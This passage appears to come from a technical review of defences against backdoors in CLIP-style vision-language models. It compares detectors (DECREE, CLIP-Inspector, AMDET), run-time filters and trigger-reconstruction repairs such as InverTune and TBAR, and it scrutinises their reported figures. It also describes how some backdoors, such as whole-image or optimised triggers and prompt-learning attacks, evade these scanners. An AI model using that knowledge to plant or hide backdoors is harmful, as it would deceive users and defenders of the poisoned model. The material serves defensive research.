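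GPT-2 doesn't fit either explanation well. Its backdoor had a trigger and false labels and entered during fine-tuning, much like the ones in CLIP, yet it survived unlearning. Size can't be the reason, since this GPT-2 has more than twice as many parameters as CLIP ViT-B/32. The trigger may be harder to unlearn, perhaps because "Disney" is an ordinary word that GPT-2 had already learned and that genuine reviews contain, so its effect may be harder to separate from normal behaviour than the effect of a patch of random noise. GPT-2 also has to generate its answer as text, and Pawelczyk and colleagues suspect that at least one of the methods failed because it damaged that ability.

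The two studies also define success differently. Pawelczyk and colleagues test whether the model behaves as if it had never been trained on the poison, and their Gaussian test can detect traces that don't affect any prediction. Abdelraheem and colleagues test only whether the trigger still works. A cleaned CLIP could therefore pass the trigger test and fail the Gaussian one, which would matter to someone who wants their data deleted but much less to someone worried about the backdoor.

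Neither study ran the two experiments that would best distinguish between the explanations. One would be to apply gradient ascent to a patch backdoor in the same ResNet-18 with the same compute budget. The other would be to plant a targeted attack with true captions in CLIP and try to unlearn it.

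## Looking for a backdoor in a finished model

A defender who has only the finished CLIP model must first find out whether it has a backdoor. For ordinary classifiers, the standard approach is trigger inversion, which means searching for an input pattern that activates a model's backdoor without knowing the real trigger. Neural Cleanse, the best-known scanner of this kind, searches each class for the smallest pattern that makes the model assign every image to that class. Making a clean model label every image "banana" takes a large pattern. If a small patch is enough for "banana" but for no other class, the model probably has a backdoor that targets "banana".

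### No list of classes to test

CLIP has no fixed classes, so an attacker can choose any text as the target. A scan of the 1,000 ImageNet classes could therefore miss a backdoor that targets a brand name.

A defender could instead train an ordinary classifier on the encoder's embeddings and scan that. Feng, Tao and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Backdoors in Pre-trained Encoders*, tried this with Neural Cleanse, which flags a model when its anomaly index exceeds 2. The encoder's backdoor target was a picture of the digit 1 from a dataset of house numbers. The scan detected the backdoor only when the classifier's task included the target. The index was 2.18 for a house-number classifier, but 1.23 for a classifier of animals and vehicles and 1.49 for one of traffic signs.

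### DECREE: the smallest pattern that makes all images alike

Feng and colleagues' method, DECREE, searches for a small pattern that gives all images nearly the same embedding. This doesn't require knowing the target, because triggered images form a tight cluster wherever the target is in the embedding space. In one backdoored encoder, adding the trigger to 1,024 random images raised their average cosine similarity from 0.24 to 0.99. In a clean encoder, the same trigger raised it only from 0.22 to 0.29.

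Let $x'$ be an image with pattern $\Delta$ applied through mask $m$, as before, and let $E$ be the image encoder. For a batch of $N$ images, DECREE solves

$$\min_{m,\Delta}\;\|m\|_1\quad\text{subject to}\quad\frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{p=1}^{N}\sum_{q=1}^{N}\cos\!\big(E(x'_p),E(x'_q)\big)>0.99$$

The quantity $\|m\|_1$ adds up the mask's values, so it measures how much of the picture the pattern replaces. (Feng and colleagues define the mask the other way round, as the share of each pixel that survives, but still print its size as the thing to minimise. Taken literally, that would favour the largest pattern, which is clearly not what they intend.)

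Every encoder has some pattern that meets the constraint, because a pattern that covers the whole picture makes all images identical. A pattern is therefore evidence of a backdoor only if it is small. DECREE divides the pattern's size by the largest possible size and flags the encoder if the ratio is below 0.1, which roughly means that the pattern covers less than a tenth of the picture. The search needs the encoder's weights, to compute gradients, and about 1,000 images, which don't need labels or captions and don't have to come from the training data.

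Feng and colleagues tested 444 encoders. DECREE flagged 2 of the 111 clean ones and missed 3 of the 333 backdoored ones. Only 96 of the encoders were CLIP models, all with a ResNet-50 and derived from a model OpenAI had released. DECREE flagged none of the 24 clean CLIP encoders. All three encoders it missed had been backdoored with Carlini and Terzis's attack, in which the target is text. It caught the other 33 encoders backdoored with that attack. Feng and colleagues suggest that using many captions for one target makes the triggered images cluster less tightly.

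The way the backdoored models were selected made these results look better. For attacks with an image target, Feng and colleagues kept only encoders on which the attack succeeded at least 99% of the time. For attacks with a text target, they kept only encoders above a cut-off on a score from Carlini and Terzis. That score measures how much more similar triggered images are to each other than ordinary images are, which is the same property DECREE uses to detect backdoors.

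DECREE also assumes that the trigger is a patch. It missed CTRL, an attack whose trigger spreads over the whole picture, giving it a ratio of about 0.23. It also missed another attack that succeeded on fewer than 10% of images. Feng and colleagues tried WaNet and SSBA but couldn't get either to work on their encoders, and concluded that such triggers pose little threat to models of this type. Abdelraheem and colleagues have since planted WaNet in CLIP, so the patch assumption is a real limitation.

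An independent test points the same way. Jin, Gourabathina and colleagues (2026), in *Poison-then-Hide*, ran DECREE on ten ResNet-50 models with a faint trigger that covered the whole image, and on ten clean ones. It flagged none of the twenty. Neural Cleanse flagged one backdoored model, but the real target was not among the five classes it ranked as most suspicious. (In five of the backdoored models the backdoor was still dormant, which makes those misses more forgivable.)

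### Searching image and text together

Two other methods search for an unknown piece of text as well as an image trigger. TIJO, which Sur and colleagues published in 2023, is for models that answer questions about pictures. An attacker can make the backdoor in such a model depend on two triggers, one in the picture and one in the question, so that a search for either alone finds nothing. TIJO therefore optimises both at once. SEER, which Zhu and colleagues published in 2024, handles the missing list of classes by treating the target text as unknown too, and searches for an image trigger and a matching text embedding.

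*CLIP-Inspector* (Jindal, Anand and colleagues, 2026) argues that TIJO, SEER and DECREE are limited by their assumption that the attacker has altered an encoder. An attacker who adapts CLIP through prompt tuning can leave both encoders unchanged. In the form of prompt tuning that the paper studies, a small added network uses each image to generate the part of the caption that would otherwise be fixed words such as "a photo of a". The prompt-learning attack BadCLIP, by Bai and colleagues, plants the backdoor in this network. The trigger barely changes the image's embedding, but it makes the network produce a prompt that shifts the caption embeddings in favour of the target. Triggered images therefore don't cluster together, so DECREE can't detect the backdoor.

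### CLIP-Inspector: one trigger per class

CLIP-Inspector returns to testing one class at a time. This is reasonable for a company that has paid someone to adapt CLIP to a known task, because the company knows its own classes. For each candidate class $c$, the method looks for a faint perturbation $\delta$ of the whole image that makes the model choose $c$:

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le 4/255}\;-\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D}\Big[l_c(x+\delta)-\max_{c'\ne c}l_{c'}(x+\delta)\Big]$$

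Here $l_c$ is the similarity between the image and the prompt for class $c$, and the limit of 4/255 keeps the change to each pixel too small to see. The bracket is the target class's similarity minus the highest similarity among the other classes. $D$ is a set of 1,000 unlabelled images that show none of the candidate classes. A backdoor trigger works on any image, so unrelated images serve nearly as well as images from the task itself.

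The search takes only 32 steps per class. A backdoor makes the search easier for its target class, so that class should end up with a high attack success rate on fresh pictures and a low average loss. CLIP-Inspector converts both measures to z-scores, which count standard deviations from the average over all classes, and subtracts the loss score from the success score. It then standardises the difference and flags the model if any class scores 2 or more.

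Jindal and colleagues tested CLIP-Inspector on 50 prompt-tuned models, one clean and four backdoored for each of ten datasets, and it classified 47 correctly. It wrongly flagged one of the ten clean models, an aircraft classifier. It missed two of the forty backdoored models, a WaNet model trained on textures and a prompt-learning BadCLIP model trained on satellite images. The class-by-class results also imply that it flagged one WaNet model for the wrong class. Versions of Neural Cleanse and Pixel Backdoor, both scanners for ordinary classifiers, did much worse, with AUROCs of 0.495 and 0.687, compared with 0.973 for CLIP-Inspector.

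With only ten clean models, the true false-alarm rate could be anything from under 1% to over 40%. The threshold is also puzzling, because if a clean model's scores followed a bell curve, the highest of 50 would exceed 2 about two times in three, far more often than the test found. The supplement also lists anomaly scores as high as 13.3, but a standardised score among 50 classes can't be higher than 7, so it is unclear which version of the score the threshold applied to. A defender should probably calibrate the threshold on models known to be clean or backdoored, as Jindal and colleagues advise.

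The bigger limitation for CLIP in general is the list of candidate classes, which in every test had at most 50 entries and included the true target. The experiments don't cover lists that lack the target, which is the normal situation for someone who downloads a general-purpose CLIP. Scanning 50 classes takes just under an hour on an A100 GPU, so scanning 1,000 would take most of a day.

CLIP-Inspector also works outside prompt tuning. It found the target in three models whose image encoders Jindal and colleagues had poisoned with Blended-style triggers. Jin and colleagues adapted it to five backdoored CLIP image encoders that they had fine-tuned as 45-class classifiers, and it flagged all five. They didn't test it on clean models, so their results provide no new evidence about false alarms.

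### Using the reconstructed trigger to remove the backdoor

Jindal and colleagues also used the reconstructed trigger to repair the model. They added it to clean pictures, gave each picture its true label, and fine-tuned the model on them. Unlike detection, this repair needs a small labelled dataset. It reduced the success rate of the prompt-learning attack BadCLIP from 98.48% to 7.61%, while clean accuracy fell from 81.76% to 81.35%. The result doesn't show whether the repair works against the better-known attack also called BadCLIP, which poisons CLIP's training data.

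Fine-tuning alone can weaken a backdoor, so the supplement compares the repair with three controls. These are the attack success rates in per cent:

| Attack | Before | Clean pictures only | Random noise added | Trigger for a wrong class | Trigger for the flagged class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt-learning BadCLIP | 99.0 | 85.2 | 73.3 | 60.3 | 7.6 |
| Blended | 99.7 | 87.3 | 40.0 | 56.0 | 7.6 |
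| WaNet | 92.7 | 82.6 | 86.5 | 70.0 | 5.3 |
| SIBA | 66.3 | 8.3 | 8.6 | 5.4 | 5.8 |

For the first three attacks, the repair clearly works because of the reconstructed trigger. WaNet is the most striking case because it warps the picture, whereas the repair used an added pattern, which can only imitate a warp. SIBA, which changes a few pixels very slightly, produced a weak backdoor that any fine-tuning removed.

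This repair changes only the small prompt network, where the backdoor was. Removing a backdoor from the image encoder, as InverTune attempts, could be harder. The test by Jin and colleagues is encouraging because their attack had poisoned the encoder. Repair with CLIP-Inspector's trigger cut the attack's success rate from more than half to 2.15%, with 95.07% clean accuracy. That success rate also counts pictures that really belong to the target class, which make up about one in 45, or 2.2%, so almost none of the backdoor was left.

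### AMDET: triggers in the text

An attacker can also poison the text encoder, so that a particular word in a caption makes it encode the whole caption as "cat". Image generators that use CLIP's text encoder would inherit the backdoor. *Assimilation Matters* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents AMDET, a scanner for backdoors of this kind.

A text encoder produces one embedding for every token in a caption. Wang and colleagues found that a trigger word makes all of these embeddings similar, with an average cosine similarity of around 0.8, an effect they call feature assimilation. Tokens in a clean encoder attend mostly to the start-of-text marker, but in a backdoored encoder they attend mostly to the trigger, whose meaning then overrides that of the other tokens.

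Words are discrete and a trigger can be many tokens long, so testing every possible trigger is impractical. AMDET instead inserts a free vector $v$ after the opening marker of 4,000 sample prompts and adjusts it by gradient descent. The loss has three terms, which push $v$ to make the token embeddings alike, to move the text's embedding away from its original position, and to make the suspect model's output differ from that of an anchor model, a trusted related model such as OpenAI's original CLIP. When Wang and colleagues removed the anchor term, AMDET detected no backdoors.

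The search often succeeds on clean encoders too, so AMDET also examines the shape of the loss around the solution. The loss forms a smooth bowl around a planted trigger but is irregular around an accidental solution. AMDET measures the curvature at many points on a two-dimensional slice. It flags the model if at least 80% of these values are positive, $v$ makes the tokens alike in 99% of test prompts, and $v$ gives the text an embedding with negative cosine similarity to the original in 95% of them.

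Wang and colleagues tested 1,800 backdoored and 1,800 clean models from three families: CLIP, LongCLIP (a version for longer captions) and SigLIP (a similar model with a different loss). The average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 89.90%. Since the two groups were equally large, the false-alarm rates follow from the published precision and recall. Each cell gives the result for text targets and then for image targets, in per cent:

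| Model family | Backdoored models caught | Clean models flagged |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 91.7 / 90.7 | 13.3 / 12.7 |
| LongCLIP | 98.0 / 94.7 | 13.0 / 13.1 |
| SigLIP | 79.7 / 78.7 | 0 / 0 |

A false-alarm rate of 13% is high for screening a public repository. If 10 of 1,000 CLIP models had a backdoor, AMDET would catch about nine and flag about 130 clean ones. The true rate may be higher, because in a second set of experiments on CLIP, with apparently the same settings, precision was only 75.65% at a recall of 97.33%. If that set also had equal numbers of clean and backdoored models, AMDET flagged 31% of the clean ones.

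AMDET needs the full weights and takes five to six minutes per model on a consumer GPU. It looks only for fixed text triggers, so it can't find a patch backdoor in the image encoder. It would probably also miss a backdoor that the anchor shares, because it rewards disagreement with the anchor.

### What scans of released models have found

Wang and colleagues found one of these accidental solutions in OpenAI's own CLIP. It is a vector that makes an image generator ignore the rest of the prompt and draw nearly the same picture every time, although nobody is known to have planted it. They compare it to universal adversarial perturbations, single patterns that fool a clean model on most inputs. The vector is less dangerous than a real trigger because it need not correspond to any word a user could type.

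The other known case is the unintentional birthday-cake backdoor that Huang and colleagues found in a released OpenCLIP model.

None of the detection studies described here reports a deliberately planted backdoor in a publicly released CLIP model. This is weak evidence that released models are safe, because the researchers examined very few of them and made the backdoored models in these tests themselves. A useful survey of released models would need a lower false-alarm rate than AMDET's, or most of the backdoors it reported would not be real.

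### Screening images at run time

Someone who uses CLIP through a company's interface cannot scan its weights, but can still check each picture before trusting the answer. BDetCLIP, by Niu and colleagues, compares the picture with several descriptions of a class, some accurate and some deliberately altered. The similarity changes a good deal between the two kinds of description for an ordinary picture, but much less for a triggered one, because the trigger largely determines its embedding. The method needs only similarity scores, and it flags suspicious pictures without altering them.

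Any such filter needs a threshold, and the attack success rate alone doesn't show whether the threshold is sensible. Jin and colleagues demonstrate this with DeDe, a filter that tries to reconstruct each picture from its embedding and rejects those it reconstructs badly. On their backdoored CLIP models, DeDe cut the attack success rate from 53% to 7%. But it also rejected 89% of the clean pictures, and it distinguished clean from triggered pictures at close to chance level.

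A newer defence, CLIPGuard, repairs pictures instead of rejecting them. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026), in *Region-Level Black-Box Defense Against Stealthy Embedding-Space Backdoors in CLIP*, designed it for users who can see only embeddings and similarity scores. CLIPGuard divides the picture into a grid, typically 8 × 8, masks one cell at a time and measures how far the embedding moves:

$$\Delta_i=\|f(x^{(i)})-f(x)\|_2$$

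where $x^{(i)}$ is the picture with cell $i$ masked. A patch that turns a street into a banana should stand out, because masking it moves the embedding a long way back toward "street". A segmentation model then outlines the objects in the most sensitive cells. CLIPGuard removes each object in turn, fills the gap with plausible background, and checks how far the embedding moves and how much the similarity to the model's top captions drops. If the combined score passes a threshold, the filled-in version replaces the original.

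Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy tested it on a ViT-B/16 fine-tuned with 10% poisoned images. On STL-10, a dataset with ten classes of animals and vehicles, the average success rate of four older attacks fell from 98.41% to 3.22%. Against the BadCLIP attack that poisons the training data, it fell from 98.23% to 3.34%. Blended was the hardest of the older attacks to remove, with a success rate of 6.19% afterwards. That is surprisingly low, because Blended's overlay covers the whole picture and leaves no separate region to cut out. They did not test WaNet, which has the same property.

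The paper gives no false-alarm rate, but the fall in clean accuracy sets a lower limit on it. CLIPGuard doesn't change the model, so only pictures that it alters can change class. Average clean accuracy on STL-10 fell from 90.04% to 83.95%, so CLIPGuard altered at least 6% of the clean pictures. Some of these false alarms are probably unavoidable, because masking the main object of an ordinary photograph also moves the embedding a long way.

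The results on the second dataset need checking. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy describe it as Imagenette, a set of ten easily distinguished ImageNet classes, but they report about 58% clean accuracy before any defence. CLIP models of similar size score about as well on all 1,000 ImageNet classes.

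## Unlearning with a reconstructed trigger

A defender who has only the finished model can build a forget set around a reconstructed trigger. The defender guesses the attacker's target, searches for a pattern that makes the model match images to that target, stamps the pattern on clean images, and uses those images to remove the backdoor. CLIP-Inspector repaired prompt-tuned models this way, with a short list of classes. The methods below apply the same approach to CLIP's image encoder, with the 1,000 ImageNet classes as possible targets.

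### Adversarial examples instead of a trigger

*Adversarial Backdoor Defense in CLIP* (Kuang, Liang and colleagues, 2024) uses adversarial examples instead of reconstructing the trigger. These are images with small changes computed to make a model misclassify them. In a backdoored model, the changes tend to push images toward the attacker's target, because the backdoor offers an easy way to cause a mistake. The method, Adversarial Backdoor Defense (ABD), treats these images as stand-ins for triggered ones and makes the model unlearn its response to them.

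Kuang and colleagues report that, compared with the clean fine-tuning defence CleanCLIP, ABD lowered the attack success rate by 53.64% for BadCLIP but by only 8.66% for BadNets and 10.52% for Blended. In a later test on ImageNet, Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy found a smaller advantage against BadCLIP, with an attack success rate of 49.56% after ABD and 61.10% after CleanCLIP. Their results warrant some caution because two other defences in the same table have identical BadCLIP success rates on two different datasets.

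### How InverTune finds the target

Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *InverTune*, use an adversarial pattern only to identify the target, and then reconstruct a trigger for it. The pattern is a universal adversarial perturbation, a single change $r$ that makes the model misclassify as many images as possible. Write $s(x,k)$ for the cosine similarity between image $x$ and the caption for class $k$, and $y$ for the image's true class. The search solves

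$$\max_{\|r\|\le\delta}\;\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\max_{k\ne y}s(x+r,k)-s(x+r,y)\Big]$$

where $\delta$ limits the size of the change. Nothing in this formula favours a particular wrong class. InverTune adds the pattern to clean images, counts how often the model now predicts each class, and picks the class whose share rose most:

$$\hat y=\arg\max_k\big[P_{\text{adv}}(k)-P_{\text{clean}}(k)\big]$$

In the main tests the attacker's target was "mushroom", and InverTune identified it for all six attacks, though by widely varying margins. With BadCLIP, the model classified 48,623 of 50,000 perturbed images as mushrooms, compared with 6 before. With WaNet, the share of mushrooms rose by 26.38 percentage points and the share of agarics, a closely related class, by 25.99, a difference of 192 images. With BadEncoder, an attack that alters the image encoder directly without using captions, the share of mushrooms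 rose by only 4.20 points, but the runner-up's share rose by just 0.58.

Sun and colleagues also offer a theorem that the perturbation will be functionally equivalent to the trigger. It assumes that the trigger shifts every image embedding by roughly the same vector, and that moving along this vector is the most efficient way to make an image resemble a wrong caption. Most of the conclusion is already in these assumptions. Their own measurements support the weaker claim that perturbed and triggered images both end up close to the mushroom caption. The two sets of images form separate clusters in the embedding space, and neither cluster overlaps with real pictures of mushrooms.

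### Rebuilding a working trigger

InverTune next looks for a mask $m$ and a pattern $\Delta$ that together turn a clean image $x$ into a triggered one, $\tilde x$. It minimises a weighted sum of four losses:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{inv}}=5\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}}+0.5\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{emb}}+\mathcal{L}_{\text{sim}}+0.01\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{mask}}$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}}=-\log\frac{\exp(s(\tilde x,\hat y)/\tau)}{\sum_k\exp(s(\tilde x,k)/\tau)},\qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{emb}}=\|E(\tilde x)-E(x)\|_2$$

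$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{sim}}=1-\mathrm{SSIM}(\tilde x,x),\qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{mask}}=\|m\|_1$$

The first loss pulls the triggered image toward the target's caption and away from the captions of other classes. The second keeps the image's embedding, scaled to length one, from moving further than necessary. The third keeps the picture looking the same, as measured by SSIM, a standard index of visual similarity. The fourth keeps the mask small. The last three are based on what an attacker would want from a trigger, so they steer the search away from patterns that simply paint a mushroom over the picture.

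The reconstructed triggers worked on 75.58% to 90.81% of images, always somewhat less often than the real ones. For the three patch attacks, the search produced a patch-like mark in the bottom right corner, where the real trigger had been. For Blended, SIG and WaNet, it produced irregular patterns that don't closely resemble the originals.

The pattern that makes CLIP classify pictures as mushrooms probably exploits the backdoor rather than an ordinary weakness of CLIP. As a control, Sun and colleagues ran the procedure on a clean CLIP. The first step picked a different class from run to run, and the patterns reconstructed for two of those classes worked on only 0.06% and 0.17% of images.

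Without the alignment loss, no reconstructed trigger worked on even 1% of images. Whether the other losses help depends on the attack. Dropping the visual-similarity loss cut the reconstructed trigger's success from 76.38% to 7.20% for SIG, but raised it from 83.73% to 90.73% for BadNets. Sun and colleagues' conclusion that each loss contributes holds for the harder triggers but not for a simple patch.

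### Making neurons respond alike

With a working trigger, InverTune can compare how the network responds to a picture with and without it. For each layer, it computes the relative change in average activation,

$$d=\frac{\|\mu_{\text{clean}}-\mu_{\text{trig}}\|_2}{\|\mu_{\text{clean}}\|_2}$$

and selects the layers where $d$ is more than one standard deviation above the mean. In a ResNet-50 with the BadCLIP backdoor, $d$ was 1.38 in the last of the four stages and at most 0.18 in the others. In ViT-B/32 the change was more evenly spread, and the fourth and fifth of the twelve blocks passed the threshold. Within each selected layer, a clustering algorithm divides the neurons into two groups by how much the trigger changes them, and InverTune keeps the group that changes more.

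It then fine-tunes only the parameters of those neurons. Write $a_i$ for the activation of neuron $i$ and $s_{\text{orig}}$ for the similarity that the backdoored model gave before tuning. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{tune}}=\sum_{i\in\text{critical}}\big(a_i(x)-a_i(\tilde x)\big)^2+\beta\,\big(s(x,y)-s_{\text{orig}}(x,y)\big)^2$$

The first term makes the selected neurons respond alike to clean and triggered images. The second keeps clean images as close to their captions as they were before. This stage takes 200 steps on a single batch of 64 clean images, while the earlier stages use 50,000 images. The whole procedure takes about two hours on one consumer GPU, half of it reconstructing the trigger.

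Sun and colleagues call this purification, and it uses no gradient ascent. It is unlearning in that the model loses a particular behaviour without retraining, and the images with the reconstructed trigger serve as the forget set. It isn't designed to reproduce the model that training without the poisoned pairs would have produced. UBT and gradient ascent only push a patched street image away from "banana", whereas InverTune pulls the model's internal response to that image toward its response to the same image without the patch, so the correct answer should return. A plot of the embeddings after tuning suggests that it does, with triggered images back among their own classes, but Sun and colleagues don't report how many triggered images the model classifies correctly.

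The second term in the loss is necessary. With $\beta=0$, clean accuracy fell to 0.12%, about the level of random guessing among 1,000 classes, probably because neurons can respond alike to clean and triggered images by barely responding to either. The attack success rate was 0.004%, so the ruined model would look like the best result by that measure alone. Raising $\beta$ increased both clean accuracy and attack success. BadCLIP succeeded 0.49% of the time with 55.25% clean accuracy at the chosen value of 0.5, and 10.65% of the time with 57.00% clean accuracy at 1.75.

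### Results, with and without the inversion

These are the ImageNet results for a ResNet-50, in per cent. The last column comes from a version that skips the reconstruction and tunes the neurons on images with the universal perturbation.

| Attack | CA before | CA after | ASR before | ASR after | ASR after, no inversion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 58.21 | 56.12 | 87.73 | 0.02 | 23.24 |
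| Blended | 58.74 | 53.50 | 96.35 | 0.14 | 89.92 |
| SIG | 58.30 | 54.27 | 82.57 | 0.28 | 58.91 |
| WaNet | 58.64 | 54.76 | 96.18 | 0.09 | 25.74 |
| BadEncoder | 53.10 | 55.84 | 80.13 | 1.02 | 67.13 |
| BadCLIP | 58.32 | 55.25 | 98.36 | 0.49 | 54.33 |

InverTune almost completely removes all six backdoors. For BadCLIP, clean accuracy falls by 3.07 points. The abstract gives 97.87 points as the average drop in attack success rate, but that is the drop for BadCLIP alone, and the average over the six attacks is 89.88. After the full method, the success rates for SIG and BadEncoder are slightly lower in the ablation (0.03% and 0.02%) than in the main results, but the difference is too small to affect the comparison.

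The last column is the strongest evidence for rebuilding the trigger. Without that step, more than half of the BadCLIP attacks still succeed, close to the rate Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy measured for ABD on ImageNet. Sun and colleagues also tried adversarial examples aimed at the mushroom class, with a separate perturbation for each image. BadCLIP still succeeded 33.42% of the time, so knowing the target helps but is not enough. There are many ways to make an image resemble a mushroom caption, and a model trained to resist some of them may still respond to the attacker's trigger.

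InverTune also worked for retrieval on COCO. BadCLIP put a mushroom caption among the top ten results for 99.28% of triggered pictures, and InverTune reduced this to 0.68%. On three other image encoders, it cut BadCLIP's success rate to 1% or less, but the transformers lost more accuracy than the ResNets. ViT-B/16 lost 7.0 points and ViT-B/32 lost 6.1.

The conference version adds tests at other poisoning rates. InverTune removed BadCLIP when the attacker had poisoned between 0.05% and 1% of the pairs. At 0.01%, or about 50 pairs, it could not identify the target, but the attack succeeded only 1.30% of the time. On a clean model, the full procedure lowered accuracy by at most 0.7 points, so a defender who doesn't know whether a model has a backdoor would do little harm by treating a clean one.

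### When the guess is wrong

A wrong guess at the target can undermine the later steps. Sun and colleagues tested this on a BadCLIP model whose target was "mushroom" by giving the later steps other labels. The attack success rate still fell to 0.97% with "agaric", but it was 49.38% with "maillot" (a swimsuit), 57.56% with "cardigan", and 78.88% with "bee".

They read the sequence as a gradual decline, in which labels that rank lower in the first step help less. The counts behind the ranking, which Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) list in a preprint of the paper, don't support that reading. The model classified no images as maillots or cardigans, with or without the perturbation, so these labels ranked third and fifth only because most other counts fell slightly. The test therefore compares one near-synonym with three unrelated words, and only the near-synonym worked.

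An attacker can also cause InverTune to guess the wrong target. *GARD* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) reran InverTune as a baseline for its own defence. Against the standard BadCLIP attack, InverTune left attack success rates of 4.70% on ViT-B/32 and 6.06% on a ResNet-50, which are higher than in the original tests but broadly confirm them. Against BadVision, whose faint optimised trigger covers the whole image, the rates were 55.70% and 33.45%. On ViT-B/32, InverTune's first step had picked "maraca" as the target, while the true target, "mushroom", ranked seventh among the model's predictions for the perturbed images.

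To test whether the wrong guess was to blame, Wang and colleagues replaced BadCLIP's patch with an optimised pattern covering the whole image and kept "banana" as the target. InverTune misidentified the target as "screen", and the attack still succeeded 72.62% of the time, compared with 93.77% before the defence. When they changed only the target, supplying the correct one, the rate fell to 3.45%. Clean accuracy was 54.59% in both runs. The reconstruction and tuning steps could handle this backdoor, so the failure came almost entirely from the first step, identifying the target.

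Wang and colleagues attribute the wrong guess to a mismatch of shapes, because their runs of InverTune used a local patch as the universal perturbation while the trigger covered the whole image. This can't be the full explanation, since Blended and SIG triggers also cover the whole image and InverTune identified the target of both in the original tests. In the rerun it also cut Blended to 1.98% and SIG to 9.91% on ViT-B/32. How the trigger is optimised probably matters too. BadVision, for instance, trains the encoder to distinguish its real trigger from other adversarial noise, which should make the backdoor harder to find by adversarial search.

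### TBAR with DECREE's triggers

Abdelraheem and colleagues reverse the order of the first two steps. They use DECREE, which doesn't need to know the target, to find a pattern, then add the pattern to images and note which ImageNet class the backdoored model predicts. They take that class as the presumed target, write captions for it from standard templates, and pair the captions with images that carry the pattern. These pairs are the forget set for TBAR or gradient ascent.

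The defender can't measure the real attack success rate, only how often the reconstructed trigger works. Abdelraheem and colleagues noticed that the real rate keeps falling after the reconstructed trigger has stopped working. Their search therefore continues to increase the coefficient $\alpha$, which sets how much of the trigger vector TBAR subtracts, typically for ten more steps. It stops sooner if clean accuracy falls below a floor, which they set at 90% for ViT-B/32 and 98% for ViT-L/14, apparently as a share of the backdoored model's accuracy. Gradient ascent had the same floor. The results, in per cent:

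| Model | Trigger | CA / ASR before | CA / ASR, gradient ascent | CA / ASR, TBAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | BadNets | 61.69 / 84.48 | 60.41 / 8.30 | 60.29 / 0.33 |
| ViT-B/32 | Blended | 61.39 / 99.67 | 56.92 / 76.40 | 55.56 / 0.90 |
| ViT-B/32 | WaNet | 61.32 / 93.12 | 60.22 / 35.67 | 56.85 / 0.64 |
| ViT-L/14 | BadNets | 74.89 / 99.93 | 74.38 / 49.32 | 74.26 / 15.28 |
| ViT-L/14 | Blended | 74.76 / 99.94 | 74.75 / 99.93 | 73.68 / 1.20 |
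| ViT-L/14 | WaNet | 74.76 / 99.80 | 74.12 / 0.00 | 74.42 / 0.00 |

Gradient ascent was about as good as TBAR with the real trigger, but it is much worse with a reconstructed one, and on ViT-L/14 it had no effect on the Blended backdoor. Abdelraheem and colleagues found that ascent often removes the backdoor if it continues, but with a large loss of clean accuracy, so the floor on clean accuracy may have stopped it too early. TBAR is less sensitive to errors in the trigger because its direction is fixed.

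TBAR's weakest result is BadNets on ViT-L/14, where the real trigger still worked on 15.28% of images. Accuracy was still at 99.2% of its starting value, above the floor, so the search probably ended because it had run out of extra steps. A defender would have seen that the reconstructed trigger no longer worked and that accuracy had barely dropped, with no sign that the real trigger sometimes still worked.

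Abdelraheem and colleagues did not test BadCLIP, because earlier work had found that DECREE doesn't detect it. But DECREE returns a pattern even for a model it doesn't flag, and that pattern might still have activated the backdoor. InverTune did reconstruct a working BadCLIP trigger, though it had the advantage of a known target.

### Why an imperfect trigger can be enough

DECREE searches for patches, but its patterns helped remove Blended and WaNet, which don't use them. The repair with CLIP-Inspector's trigger also worked on WaNet. These patterns need to have the same effect inside the network as the real trigger, but they don't need to look like it. If a pattern activates the same link to the target, weakening that link also weakens the real trigger.

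Wang and colleagues provide more direct evidence. They took a BadCLIP model whose trigger was a 16 × 16 pixel patch in the bottom right corner, and optimised a 32 × 32 pixel patch in the centre to move each image's embedding as far as possible. The optimisation used neither the target nor the real trigger. The attacker's target still gained the most probability of all 1,000 classes, although the average gain was only 3.43 points.

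Sun and colleagues found that one reconstructed trigger can help against two backdoors. In a model with separate BadCLIP triggers for "mushroom" and "lemon", the reconstructed mushroom trigger also put "lemon" among the top three predictions for 77.90% of images. One round of tuning cut the two success rates from about 98% to 0.62% and 2.20%. In a model with four backdoors, three still worked on more than a fifth of images after the first round, and a second round brought all four success rates below 2.4%. Clean accuracy fell from 58.40% to 54.81% over the two rounds.

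For TBAR, a simple model explains both why an imperfect trigger can work and what it costs. Suppose that the vector estimated from the reconstructed trigger is

$$\hat\tau_{\text{rec}}\approx c\,\tau_t+n$$

where $\tau_t$ is the real trigger's vector, $c$ is a number between 0 and 1, and $n$ is whatever the model learned that has nothing to do with the backdoor. Removing the whole backdoor requires $\alpha=1/c$, which also subtracts $n/c$ from the weights. The worse the reconstruction, the smaller $c$ is and the greater the collateral damage. It would also make sense that the reconstructed trigger stops working first, since $n$ contains features specific to it.

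The accuracy figures for ViT-B/32 fit this account. For Blended, TBAR lowered clean accuracy by 0.9 points with the real trigger and by 5.8 with DECREE's. For WaNet, the drops were 1.2 and 4.5 points. For BadNets, whose real trigger is a patch of the kind DECREE looks for, clean accuracy fell no further with the reconstructed trigger than with the real one.

### Targets outside ImageNet

Both methods choose the target from ImageNet's class names, so neither can identify a target outside that list. Sun and colleagues argue that this rarely matters. The 1,000 classes come from WordNet, a database that arranges words by meaning, and cover a wide range of objects, so a target outside the list should have a class close to it in meaning. Their evidence is the test in which "agaric" served in place of "mushroom".

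That is close to the most favourable case, because an agaric is a kind of mushroom. The results for "maillot", "cardigan" and "bee" are a better guide to what happens when nothing on the list is close to the target. Most ImageNet classes are animals and physical objects, and none seems an obvious substitute for a company, a politician or a slogan. All the targets in the InverTune experiments are ImageNet classes, so none of the experiments tests the argument directly.

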